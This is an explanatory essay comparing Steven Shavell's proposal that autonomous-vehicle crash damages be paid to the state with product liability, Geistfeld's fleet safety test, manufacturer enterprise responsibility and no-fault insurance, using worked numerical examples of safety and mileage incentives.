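# Steven Shavell's proposal that crash damages be paid to the state, compared with rival liability schemes for autonomous vehicles

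## What does Shavell propose, and why should the damages go to the state?

Accident liability law makes people pay for harm they cause to others. The prospect of paying gives people a reason to avoid accidents (deterrence), and the payment covers some or all of the victim's loss (compensation). Courts mostly apply fault-based liability to road crashes, under which a driver who causes a crash owes damages only if they drove less carefully than the law requires.

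A fully autonomous vehicle has passengers but no driver whose conduct can be judged. If it speeds or strays from its lane, the cause may be its software. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Steven Shavell (2019) proposed replacing the fault rule with a rule called liability to the state. When two vehicles collide, whoever is liable for each vehicle pays the state for the other side's loss, regardless of fault. Neither victim receives damages.

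Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, had in mind a time when nearly all traffic is autonomous, which the forecasts he cites place between the late 2030s and the 2060s. But driverless cars already carry passengers. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that by the end of 2025 Waymo's robotaxis had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Driverless cars still crash because parts fail, roads are bad, pedestrians step into traffic, and software has design errors.

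### Care, mileage and insurance

The main alternative to fault is strict liability, under which a person who causes an accident pays for the harm no matter how careful he was. Conventionally, he pays the victim. Shavell notes in his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

The economic case for strict liability rests on a distinction that Shavell drew in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) between care, which is how safely people do something, and activity level, which is how much they do it. For cars, activity level mainly means miles travelled. A fault rule encourages care because drivers avoid liability by meeting the standard. But drivers who meet it owe nothing for the crashes that still happen, so they have no reason to consider those crashes when deciding whether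 to make another trip. Strict liability makes drivers pay for those crashes too, so each extra mile adds to the damages they can expect to pay.

First-party insurance, such as health insurance or collision cover on one's own car, pays for the policyholder's own losses, whoever caused them. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people.

### Two cars collide

Shavell argues that strict liability for the makers of driverless cars, which many commentators have recommended, achieves nothing when both parties to an accident are cars.

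In Shavell's example, vehicles owned by A and B collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. With no liability, each owner would bear $25,000. Under conventional strict liability, A and B pay each other $25,000. The payments cancel, so each still bears $25,000. Under liability to the state, A bears A's own loss, pays the state $25,000 for B's loss, and receives no damages, so A bears the full $50,000.

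| Rule | A's own loss | A pays | A receives | Cost of the crash to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | nothing | nothing | $25,000 |
| Conventional strict liability | $25,000 | $25,000 to B | $25,000 from B | $25,000 |
| Liability to the state | $25,000 | $25,000 to the state | nothing | $50,000 |

In a collision between cars, absolute liability has the same effect as no liability, because each party is both an injurer and a victim and gets back in the second role what it pays in the first. In the usual strict liability case, the injurer and the victim are separate. A blasting company, for example, pays its neighbour and never collects, so liability changes what it has at stake.

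The amount A stands to lose matters because it governs two decisions that A makes long before any crash: how safe a vehicle to buy, and how far to travel in it. Shavell supposes that A travels 10,000 miles a year and B 15,000, and that their vehicles come close enough to collide 50 times. He calls these near approaches encounters. With A in a $30,000 vehicle and B in a $35,000 one, the chance of a crash in any encounter is 0.3%, which makes 0.15 crashes a year. (He concedes that real figures would be far lower.)

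Suppose that A could spend another $1,000 on a safer vehicle that cuts the chance of a crash per encounter to 0.25%. Over 50 encounters, that prevents 0.025 crashes. At $50,000 a crash, this is worth $1,250 to society, more than the vehicle's extra cost. But if A loses only $25,000 in a crash, A saves only $625 and won't spend the $1,000. Under liability to the state, A saves the whole $1,250 and buys the safer vehicle.

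The same reasoning applies to mileage. If A drives another 1,000 miles, A can expect five more encounters and 0.015 more crashes, at a cost to society of $750. With no liability, or with conventional strict liability, A bears only $375 of that cost. If the extra travel is worth $500 to A, A will therefore make the trip, leaving society $250 worse off. Under liability to the state, A would bear the full $750 and so stays home.

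The damages go to the state only to keep them from the other owner, because payments between A and B would cancel out and remove the incentive. The argument does not depend on whether the state needs or deserves the money. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2021), remarks that on this logic one might as well dump the damages into the deep sea. Shavell does not say what the state should do with the money.

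The general form of the argument needs only a few symbols. Let h be the loss that each party suffers in a crash. A traveller chooses x, the cost of the vehicle, which stands for its safety, and y, the miles. Everyone else has chosen x̂ and ŷ. The traveller has k·y·ŷ encounters, where k is a constant, so encounters rise in proportion to the mileage of both sides. The chance that an encounter ends in a crash is q(x, x̂), and b(y) is what the travel is worth to the traveller. Someone who bears only his own losses will maximise

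b(y) − x − k·y·ŷ·q(x, x̂)·h

whereas the choice that is best for society maximises

b(y) − x − k·y·ŷ·q(x, x̂)·2h.

The expressions differ only by the factor of 2, which is there because in every crash the traveller loses h and a stranger also loses h. At the social optimum, the last dollar spent on safety saves one dollar of expected losses, and the last mile travelled is worth the expected losses it adds, with each crash counted as 2h. Each party must therefore face 2h, as it does under liability to the state. Under no liability or conventional strict liability, each party faces only h. A buyer who faces h stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce his own expected losses by one dollar, even though it would reduce society's by two.

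Shavell's result is a little weaker than it sounds. He shows that, without the right rule, each person buys too little safety and travels too far *given what everyone else does*. If everyone travels too far, each person is more likely to crash and safety becomes more valuable to buyers, so vehicles could end up safer than in the ideal outcome. He also proves that the ideal outcome is an equilibrium under liability to the state, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, but he does not prove that it is the only equilibrium.

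### When the maker pays

Most proposals for autonomous vehicles would make the manufacturer liable instead of the owner. Shavell argues that this makes no essential difference, because the manufacturer would pass its liability costs on to the owner through a mileage fee.

Under conventional strict liability of makers, A's maker pays B $25,000 and B's maker pays A $25,000, so the crash leaves neither owner with a loss. But in a competitive industry makers sell at cost, and expected damages are one of their costs, so A's maker has to recover them from A. If it did so through the vehicle's price, A, having paid up front, would travel another 1,000 miles even if the travel were worth only $100, although those miles cost the maker $375 in expected damages. The price would have to cover all this low-value travel, and buyers would be worse off than if they paid by the mile. The maker therefore sells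 the vehicle at its production cost and adds a fee equal to its expected damages per mile, which comes to $375 per 1,000 miles, or $3,750 for A's 10,000. The fee will be easy to collect because autonomous vehicles will record their mileage electronically.

With that fee, A is in the same position as with no liability law. The safer vehicle would lower the yearly fee by $625, from $3,750 to $3,125, which again is too little to justify spending $1,000. Another 1,000 miles would cost A $375, again half of the social cost.

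If the makers pay the state instead, A pays the same fee but also bears A's own losses, because B's maker no longer pays A damages. The safer vehicle now saves A $625 in fees and another $625 in expected losses, while the extra 1,000 miles cost A $375 in fees and another $375 in expected losses. A therefore makes the right decision about both which vehicle to buy and how far to drive.

Shavell argues that a carmaker has as much reason to build safe cars without liability as it does under strict liability. Without liability, customers would bear $25,000 in every crash, so they would pay accordingly for safety. Strict liability replaces this market pressure with equal legal pressure. The argument holds only if customers can tell a safe vehicle from an unsafe one.

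### What the result depends on

Shavell assumes that buyers know how safe each vehicle is, because makers sell each type in large numbers and independent bodies, and perhaps government agencies, will test them. He also assumes that makers compete and can observe mileage, and that every accident involves exactly two vehicles.

The argument depends less on the assumption of equal losses than it seems to. Suppose A loses $25,000 and B loses $20,000, so the crash costs society $45,000. Under conventional strict liability, A bears B's $20,000 loss and B bears A's $25,000 loss. This no longer exactly matches the outcome under no liability, but the average owner still bears half of the social loss. Under liability to the state, each would bear the full $45,000.

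Risk neutrality is the assumption that people treat a 10% chance of losing $10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. Real people dislike risk and would buy insurance. An owner who is liable to the state would want first-party insurance for their own loss and liability insurance for what they owe the state. (If the maker is liable, the owner needs only first-party insurance.) Shavell expects liability insurance to preserve the incentives, because insurers could observe a vehicle's mileage and safety and would base premiums on both. He makes this point only about liability premiums, but it has to hold for first-party premiums too. If the first-party premium were flat, owners would ignore their own $25,000 loss when deciding whether to take an extra trip, which would remove half of the incentive.

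Shavell also assumes that A and B are strangers who decide separately. When A considers buying a safer vehicle, A counts only the $50,000 that a crash would cost A, which equals the true social cost. This answers the objection that owners would overspend on safety and travel too little because together they bear $100,000 for a crash that does $50,000 of damage. Half of that $100,000 is a transfer to the state, and neither owner counts the other's share. Shavell agrees that the owners would overspend and travel too little if they decided jointly. He gives no figure, but on his numbers such a pair would be willing to pay up to $2,500 for a safety improvement worth $1,250. The argument is therefore weaker where one company runs many of the vehicles that might hit each other.

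The 2019 working paper also assumes that every vehicle is autonomous. In the abstract of the journal version, *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Shavell writes more cautiously that vehicles will be "predominantly" autonomous and driver fault "largely" irrelevant, where he had earlier called it irrelevant without qualification. The claims about liability are the same in both abstracts, and Wagner's summary of the journal article includes the working paper's two-car argument, mileage fee and payment to the state. The logic does not require autonomy, since Shavell says in the working paper that the rule would give proper incentives in any accident, including one between human drivers.

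### Earlier versions of the idea

The core of Shavell's argument is about fifty years older than his proposal. In *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968), the Columbia economist William Vickrey pointed out that lawyers combine the question of how much to charge people who cause accidents with the question of how much to pay people who suffer them. An economist would separate the two questions, since the amounts need not match. Letting them differ was later called decoupling. Vickrey concluded that each party to a two-car crash should bear the full cost of the crash, regardless of fault and with no offset for the party's own injuries. The parties would together pay for the accident twice over, because it would not have happened if either car had been absent.

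Vickrey saw that this is not always true. Some cars would have hit something else anyway, and drivers are more cautious in heavy traffic. He looked at accident counts from California freeways for 1960 to 1962 and found that an added vehicle-mile brought 1.46 times the average number of accidents on four-lane freeways, rising to 1.60 times on eight-lane freeways. Shavell's formula implies a ratio of exactly 2, since encounters quadruple when everyone's mileage doubles, though neither he nor Vickrey makes this comparison. Part of the gap may not matter for the proposal, because the counts probably include single-car crashes, for which nobody would owe the state anything on account of a second car. If the rest comes from drivers taking more care in dense traffic, charging both sides in full would overcharge them somewhat, at least on roads with human drivers. The figures are old and measure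 the number of accidents, not their cost, so Vickrey himself warned against relying on them.

Vickrey also anticipated the mileage fee. Motorists pay for insurance by the year, so the premium discourages them from owning a car but not from driving one they already own. He suggested basing premiums on odometer readings, or including an insurance charge in the price of tyres or gasoline.

Shavell believes that Peter Diamond's *Single Activity Accidents* (1974) gave the first formal model of accidents among people who all do the same thing, such as driving. Diamond mainly studied the care drivers take under the fault rule and did not study mileage, but Shavell credits him with observing that strict liability cancels itself out between drivers. Jerry Green remarked in passing, in a 1976 article on the structure of liability laws, that damages paid to the state would lead everyone to take the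 right amount of care.

In a 1980 article, Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can induce both injurers and victims to behave efficiently, which is the obstacle his later proposal gets around. To choose the right activity level, each side has to bear the entire loss, and under an ordinary liability rule they cannot both do so, because whatever one pays the other receives. In a footnote he mentioned one solution, adding a tax on the injurer's activity to a negligence rule. In his 1987 book on accident law he observed that payments to the state would remove the obstacle, and a footnote in the 2005 survey repeats that both sides will choose care and activity correctly if injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. Jörg Finsinger and Mark Pauly had recommended much the same thing in 1990 as a general principle of liability, and Wagner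 takes the name "double liability" from their article.

The scheme may not be liability at all. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) describes it as in effect a Pigouvian tax on accidents, meaning a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others, and Shavell admits that calling it "liability" is a minor abuse of language. He says the idea stayed in footnotes for so long because it departs radically from existing tort law, and because in most kinds of accident people who owed the state money would keep quiet about what had happened. Autonomous vehicles will record their own movements, so he thinks crashes between them are an unusually good place to try it.

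## How does it differ from product liability and from Geistfeld's fleet safety test?

Under liability to the state, nobody has to establish why a crash happened. In a product liability case, the injured person can recover damages from the maker only by proving that the vehicle was defective.

Suppose that a driverless car fails to detect a cyclist against a bright sky and hits her, breaking her wrist. She sues the maker. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, sets out the three kinds of defect she could allege. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a badly fitted camera lens. A design defect lies in the design itself, so every car of that model has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. If the camera was sound and the software ran as the maker built it, her claim has to be about the design. (A warning to the car's owner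 would hardly have helped her.)

Some state courts judge a design by asking whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most use a risk-utility test, which weighs the danger against the cost of reducing it. The American Law Institute adopted the risk-utility test in its 1998 Restatement on product liability. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its Restatements of the law. Under its version of the test, the claimant must normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

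If a brake hose bursts, an engineer can point to a stronger hose, but a better design is harder to identify for driving software. Traffic is too varied for fixed "if-then" rules, as Advocate's *Preventing a collision with the future* explains, so developers train the software on data from millions of miles. No single line of code makes the car fail to detect cyclists against a bright sky. The cyclist's experts would have to propose different training or an extra sensor, then show that the changed system would have detected her in time, at a reasonable cost, and without new mistakes, such as braking for every patch of glare and causing other crashes. To test any of this they would probably need the maker's logs, its training data and a simulator, and few lawyers would take on that work for a broken wrist.

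Claimants lost early trials over Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver rather than replacing one. In November 2023 a jury in Riverside County, California, voted nine to three to reject a claim that a design defect had caused a fatal crash, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The lawyer for a driver who lost another case told the Daily Journal that product defect is "a much heavier load to carry" than negligence. But in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a crash that had killed a bystander. All of these cases had a driver who could share the blame, but the cyclist's case would not.

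### Shavell's two results

Shavell objects to defect rules less for the cost of proof than for the incentives they create, which he argues would be wrong even if courts could tell perfectly which vehicles were safe enough.

In his model, a maker is at fault if it sells a vehicle less safe than the social optimum. A, from the earlier example, is choosing between a $30,000 vehicle and a safer one at $31,000, and only the safer one meets the standard. Suppose first that a maker at fault owes damages to the owner of the other vehicle. If A buys the cheaper vehicle, its maker expects to pay damages and charges A $3,750 a year in mileage fees. A also expects to bear $3,750 in losses, since B's vehicle meets the standard and B's maker owes nothing. The total is $7,500 on top of the $30,000 price. If A buys the safer vehicle, A pays no fee but spends an extra $1,000 on the vehicle and expects to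 bear $3,125 in losses, for a total of $4,125 above $30,000. A therefore buys the safer vehicle, which is the socially optimal choice.

This rule leads to too much driving. Once every vehicle meets the standard, no maker owes damages and no owner pays a mileage fee. Another 1,000 miles then costs A $312.50 in expected losses but costs society $625, so A will make some trips that are not worth their full cost.

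Shavell's formal result is only that mileage is "generally suboptimal", because it could be too low as well as too high. A vehicle that travels more ought to be safer, so the standard may rise with mileage. An owner who travels further might then have to buy a safer vehicle, which protects strangers on every mile and not only on the added ones. That benefit could in principle outweigh the extra danger, and owners would then travel too little. Mileage is certain to be excessive if the standard does not vary with distance traveled.

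Now suppose that a maker at fault owes damages only to its own buyer. With the cheaper vehicle, A pays $30,000 plus a mileage fee of $3,750, for a total of $33,750, and the maker compensates A for any crash losses. With the safer vehicle, A pays $31,000 and bears $3,125 in losses, for a total of $34,125. A therefore buys the cheaper vehicle, although the safer one would leave society $250 better off. The damages don't change A's choice because A has already paid for them through the fee. Shavell proves that the outcome is the same as with no liability, whatever standard the court sets.

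He uses "product liability" only for this second rule, but US law is broader. The Restatement provision he quotes covers harm to "persons or property" and does not require the victim to have bought anything, and bystanders such as the cyclist can sue. US product liability therefore combines the two rules.

Shavell does not work out the combination, but his figures make it possible. The maker of a substandard vehicle would now expect to pay both A and B, so its fee would be $7,500. A would recover A's own losses, and the cheaper vehicle would cost $37,500 in all. A would buy the safer one, which would still cost $34,125. On these figures, actual product liability leads to the right level of safety and too much travel, just as the first rule does. The finding that product liability achieves nothing applies to a narrower rule than the one courts use.

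This more favourable result assumes that courts set the standard correctly, and Shavell doubts that they can. Making an autonomous vehicle involves many safety decisions. He asks how a court would decide whether sensors should be able to detect black ice, how vehicles should communicate to avoid crashes, or how thoroughly a maker should test the strength of a modified material. Courts will sometimes demand too much, sometimes too little, and sometimes overlook a precaution altogether. Even when they set the right standard, they may be unable to tell whether the maker met it.

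Under strict liability, courts don't need to know any of this. The maker of the car that hit the cyclist would compare the cost of handling glare better with the damages it could expect to avoid, and would do the same for precautions that courts don't know about. Strict liability has this advantage whoever receives the damages.

### Geistfeld's fleet safety test

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, proposed that courts could judge driving software by how often its fleet crashes, without examining how the software works. The same operating system drives every car in a fleet, so the fleet in effect has a single driver, with a far longer record than any human's. A court can use that record instead of reconstructing why one car failed to detect a cyclist.

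Under Geistfeld's test, a maker meets its design duty if premarket testing shows that the fleet, when working properly, is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The maker must also warn buyers that some risk of a crash remains. Geistfeld proposes that it do this by disclosing the annual premium for insuring the vehicle, which insurers would calculate from the fleet's data. Pankey points out that buyers could then compare premiums before choosing a vehicle. The premium would also give buyers the knowledge of vehicle safety that Shavell assumes they have.

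A maker that passes the test would still owe damages for some crashes. It would be strictly liable for malfunctions, whether hardware broke or a programming error stopped the operating system from working properly. It would also be strictly liable, with a qualification, if someone hacked the system. A maker could also be liable for failing to warn about conditions in which the car should not operate, and for negligence if it designed the car to favour its buyers over bystanders.

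Geistfeld's larger aim is to speed up a technology that he expects to save lives. He believes that differences between state laws hold makers back by leaving them unsure what they might owe. He wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to turn the testing and disclosure duties into national rules. In most states, a maker that complied would also satisfy its duties under tort law. In the other states, the federal rules would override claims based on a different standard. A maker that broke the rules would be liable for that reason alone.

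Pankey lists a third proposed rule, a duty to update the software after sale. In her example, a car hits a black cat on a black road, and the maker then corrects every car in the fleet. She supports the plan but doubts that federal regulators will soon adopt anything so ambitious. As an example of their pace, she cites a March 2022 rule that only adapted existing standards for protecting occupants to vehicles without steering wheels. She also suspects that cost and public distrust, along with legal uncertainty, hold the technology back.

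### Above and below the line

An example with invented figures shows the contrast with Shavell's proposal. Suppose conventional cars have 400 crashes per 100 million miles, so the line is 200. Two makers, P and Q, each have a fleet that covers 100 million miles a year, with crash rates that match their premarket tests. Each crash is with another maker's car and costs each side $25,000. No crash involves a malfunction, and both makers gave adequate warnings.

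| Fleet | Crashes a year | Losses to the other side | Maker owes victims under Geistfeld's test | Maker owes under liability to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 190 | $4.75 million | nothing | $4.75 million |
| Q | 210 | $5.25 million | up to $5.25 million | $5.25 million |

P passes, so the people its cars hit must bear their losses or claim on their own insurance. Q fails and faces design claims, though not every claimant will necessarily win. The two fleets are almost equally dangerous, yet P owes nothing and Q may owe over $5 million. Under liability to the state, their bills differ by only $500,000, the cost to others of Q's 20 extra crashes.

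Q has a strong reason to prevent ten more crashes and pass the test, but P has too little reason to improve. Suppose P could prevent another 90 crashes a year by spending $3 million a year on better software. That would save society $4.5 million in crash losses. P would save nothing in damages, and its customers would save only their own share of the losses, $2.25 million, so they would not pay $3 million for the improvement. Under liability to the state, P's customers would also gain the other $2.25 million through lower mileage fees, and P would make the change.

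The test has the same weakness on mileage as the first of Shavell's rules. Owners of P's cars pay nothing towards the losses of the people their cars hit, however far the cars travel. The disclosed annual premium would not fix this unless it varied with mileage, as Vickrey saw.

Geistfeld's test may also be too easy to pass. Waymo's fleet is more than five times as safe as human drivers, judging by its reported record of injury crashes. If premarket tests had shown the same, Waymo would have passed easily and would face no design claim over properly functioning software, even if it ignored a cheap improvement. Regulators could raise the threshold as the technology improves, but they would then need the kind of knowledge that Shavell thinks courts lack.

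A comparison with conventional vehicles also makes most sense while many of them are on the road. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) would keep existing product liability for the early part of that period. They expect it to fit less well as automation spreads, and they question whether the concept of "defect" will be worth retaining. Once about a quarter of registered vehicles are highly automated, they would replace product liability with a compensation fund. Shavell's model describes an even later stage, when almost no human drivers remain. A legislature could therefore adopt Geistfeld's test now and Shavell's rule decades later without contradicting itself.

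### Geistfeld's later work

Under the fleet test, the maker's liability depends largely on what counts as a malfunction. If the car malfunctioned when it failed to detect the cyclist, the maker is strictly liable to her. If the software was working properly but wasn't good enough to detect her, liability depends on the fleet's record. The distinction is hard to draw for software that has learned from data, because nobody specified what the system should do in that exact light.

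Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, has since proposed a way to draw that line. The 1998 Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. No maker intends a safeguard to fail, so every failure could bring strict liability, and a maker could be penalised for adding safeguards, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". He would ask instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning. The article is about AI in general, but it suggests that failing to detect the cyclist once would not by itself be a malfunction, because the maker had told buyers to expect some crashes, even though the cyclist was not a buyer and received no warning.

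Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also argues against scholars who would abandon proof of defect. He says many of them favour strict liability for businesses that sell AI systems because they think the systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. But people already insure themselves against injury, he replies, and a broad right to damages would make them pay again for much of the same protection. If that extra cost exceeds the benefit of greater safety, he argues, strict liability harms the people it is supposed to protect. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and note that existing policies already cover some of it. Even if cover is available, though, it can cost more than it is worth.

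Geistfeld's argument is weaker against liability to the state, which gives victims no damages and so does not duplicate their own insurance. But vehicle owners would still pay the charge through their mileage fees, leaving them worse off by that amount unless greater safety made up for it or the state returned the money.

Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale are now the lead drafters of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which is meant to guide courts on bodily injury and property damage. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024, and its drafts are open only to members and participants, who include Abraham and Wagner. In an interview summarised in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld described the task as working out what existing law, "properly adapted to this new technology,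 would require". That approach leaves room for something like his fleet test, which builds on doctrines that most states already accept, but little room for Shavell's rule. Courts award damages to the people who were harmed, so a legislature would almost certainly have to act before the money could go to the state.

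## How does it differ from manufacturer enterprise responsibility and no-fault insurance?

Abraham and Rabin's plan, manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER), would also need legislation, in its case from Congress. People injured by highly automated vehicles would claim on a national fund financed by the vehicles' makers. The plan is modeled on workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault, while employees mostly give up the right to sue them in return.

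MER would apply to vehicles that can drive themselves, either everywhere or only in certain conditions, without a human standing by to take over. It would start once these made up about a quarter of registered vehicles, a threshold Abraham and Rabin describe as a placeholder.

### How MER would work

The cyclist with the broken wrist would only have to show that her injury arose "out of the operation" of the car, and would no longer have to propose a better design for its software. She would send her claim to the car owner's insurer, which would pass it to the fund for a commission. If the fund refused to pay, she could take the dispute to an administrative judge. Pedestrians, motorcyclists and the car's occupants would have the same rights.

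The fund would pay all of a claimant's medical bills, apart from small charges such as $25 for a visit to the doctor, and up to $1 million in lost wages. People with certain permanent or long-term injuries would also receive up to $500,000 for non-economic loss, such as pain and suffering, according to a fixed schedule. The heirs of someone killed would receive up to $1 million. The cyclist would recover her lost wages and most of her medical bills, but probably nothing for pain if her wrist healed. Buyers could pay for extra cover when they bought the vehicle.

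MER would not pay for property damage, because most owners already insure their property. It also would not pay for injuries an owner caused by neglecting maintenance, failing to install a software update or modifying the vehicle. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car might also get nothing, since the injury would hardly arise from the car's operation.

In exchange, victims would lose the ordinary product liability claim, even for a conventional defect such as failed brakes. Abraham and Rabin argue that if those claims survived alongside the fund, the parties would fight over whether the brakes or the automated system had caused the crash. Victims could still seek punitive damages from a manufacturer that had behaved outrageously, where state law allows, and could sue outsiders such as a hacker or a vandal who dropped something from a bridge.

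Crashes between automated and conventional cars would remain common for decades. Abraham and Rabin set out three options for people in the conventional car. These people could keep their present right to sue, claim on the fund at the automated car maker's expense, or claim on compulsory first-party insurance with the same benefits as MER. Under all three options, people in the automated car would claim on the fund, and Abraham and Rabin would prefer that they lose the right to sue the other driver.

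If people in the conventional car could claim on the fund, the automated car's maker would pay for the injuries on both sides and the human driver would pay for neither, even if the driver's carelessness caused the crash. Abraham and Rabin accept that this is a powerful objection to letting them claim, and suggest excluding egregiously negligent drivers. If liability to the state applied to both vehicles, the driver and the maker would each have to pay for the other side's loss.

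### MER in Shavell's model

Shavell lists Abraham and Rabin's article among those that overlook how strict liability cancels itself out, but does not analyze MER. The closest rule in his paper makes each maker compensate its own buyers. MER has much the same effect in a crash between two automated vehicles, because the fund would eventually charge each maker for claims arising from its own vehicles. A's maker would pay for A's injuries and recover the money from A, and B's maker would do the same with B. A would therefore bear $25,000 of a $50,000 crash, the same as with no liability.

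Abraham and Rabin see an advantage in making each manufacturer pay for injuries to the occupants of its own cars, as manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) would. Suppose two cars avoid each other by exchanging signals, but one car's transmitter fails and they collide. The other car's maker would still have to pay for its occupants' injuries, so it would have a reason to design cars that can cope with other cars' failures. But a maker would have no such reason to protect people in cars made by others. MER could reward a maker for building a heavier vehicle that kept its own occupants safe and did more damage to whatever it hit. Under liability to the state, the maker would have to pay for that damage.

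MER is not equivalent to no liability when the victim is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The car's occupants usually suffer little in such a crash, and the maker pays for the victim's injuries, so the maker bears nearly all of the loss. Under liability to the state, the maker would bear the same loss but the victim would receive nothing. MER therefore makes vehicles as safe for pedestrians as liability to the state would, as long as the injuries fall within MER's limits. If a pedestrian lost $3 million in wages, the maker would pay only $1 million of it under MER.

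Those limits matter less in a crash between two cars, because with or without them A bears A's own losses and none of B's. If A's losses exceed the cap, A bears the excess directly instead of paying for it through the maker's charges.

How the maker recovers its costs matters more. Abraham and Rabin expect manufacturers to add the cost of MER to the vehicle's purchase price, which they say would prevent an "excessive" number of automated vehicles. They cite Shavell's 1980 article on activity levels in support, but a higher price affects how many vehicles people buy, not how far they travel in them.

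Suppose $15,000 of A's $25,000 loss is for injuries and $10,000 is for damage to the vehicle. With no liability, another 1,000 miles would cost A $375 in expected losses, compared with a cost to society of $750. If the purchase price includes the cost of MER, A has already paid for the injuries, so the extra miles would cost A only $150 in expected damage to the vehicle. MER would then discourage travel less than having no liability. Competition might correct this, since Shavell shows that a buyer is better off paying by the mile.

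In the fund's early years, makers would have a further reason to neglect safety. Abraham and Rabin would charge them by market share, because there would not yet be enough data to charge each maker for its own vehicles' claims. If a maker with a fifth of the market improved its vehicles, its charges would fall by only a fifth of what the fund saved.

Later, a large market share would make MER more effective. Suppose a quarter of the vehicles A might hit come from A's maker, and all losses are injuries that MER covers. Preventing one of A's crashes would save the maker $25,000 for A's injuries. One time in four, it would also save the maker $25,000 for injuries in the other vehicle, for an average total saving of $31,250. Shavell's formula leaves out this second saving, which would also arise under liability to the state. Under that scheme, the maker would save $31,250 in payments and A would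 avoid a $25,000 loss. The total of $56,250 is more than the crash costs society, so makers with large market shares might spend too much on safety.

### Can buyers judge safety?

Shavell's claim that strict liability achieves nothing in two-car crashes holds only if buyers know how safe each vehicle is, so that market pressure can replace liability.

Abraham and Rabin doubt that this pressure would be strong. They consider a system in which owners insure themselves and pay higher premiums for more dangerous vehicles. Buyers would have to get insurance quotes before choosing a vehicle and let the differences affect their choice. Makers would then have to work out how much of any change in sales was due to the premiums, and redesign their vehicles accordingly. Abraham and Rabin argue that requiring makers to pay would be simpler and more precise.

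The disagreement changes how much of a $50,000 crash loss a maker considers when deciding how safe to make a vehicle. The table assumes that MER covers all losses, that the fund charges makers for their own vehicles' claims, and that each maker has a small market share.

| Rule | If buyers can judge safety | If buyers cannot judge safety |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | close to nothing |
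| Conventional strict liability of makers | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| MER | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Liability of makers to the state | $50,000 | $25,000 |

If buyers can judge safety, manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) does no more to make vehicles safe for each other than first-party insurance would. Abraham and Rabin would then lose their main reason for requiring manufacturers to pay, although MER would still protect pedestrians and spare victims from having to prove a defect.

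If buyers cannot judge safety, MER is much better than no liability, and Shavell's equivalence between the two fails. His own rule also loses its safety advantage. Under liability to the state, the manufacturer pays only for the other party's loss, and buyers' demand for safety is supposed to give it a reason to reduce their own losses. Buyers who cannot tell a safe vehicle from a dangerous one do not create that incentive.

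Either scheme could give buyers some of the safety information they lack. Abraham and Rabin suggest telling buyers what the fund has charged the maker for each model. A mileage fee under liability to the state would inform buyers in a similar way, because a vehicle that often injures people in other cars probably crashes often enough to endanger its own occupants. Companies that buy fleets of robotaxis would also know far more about safety than a family choosing one car.

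But a private buyer chooses a car once, and the maker can keep changing its software for years. After the sale, a maker that owes nothing for crashes has less reason to keep improving the software, apart from protecting its reputation with future buyers. Under MER or liability to the state, it would keep paying for crashes. Abraham and Rabin have the better argument on this point, at least for privately owned cars.

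A legislature could also combine the two schemes, although neither article proposes it. Each maker would compensate its own occupants, as under MER, and pay the state for the other side's loss. The maker would then pay the whole $50,000 whether or not buyers understood safety, and injured people would still receive compensation. The vehicle's price or the mileage fee would have to cover both payments.

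### No-fault insurance

No-fault insurance already separates compensation from blame. Each driver buys first-party insurance against injury, and the law limits the right to sue. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) dates the first such scheme to Saskatchewan in 1946 and the first in the United States to Massachusetts in 1971. Sixteen states had one by 1975, and Abraham and Rabin counted twelve in 2019.

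In every no-fault state, victims can still sue if their losses exceed a set dollar amount or their injuries meet a set definition of "serious." Some other states have "add-on" schemes, which require or offer no-fault benefits without restricting the right to sue.

Reformers hoped to save money on lawyers. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 study by the research organisation RAND that found that legal fees on both sides took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car crash lawsuits. A 1991 RAND study estimated that a true no-fault system would reduce transaction costs from 33% to 26%. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog quotes RAND researchers as saying that, under most no-fault plans, these savings lower total costs by only about 10%. Any further saving has to come from paying victims less.

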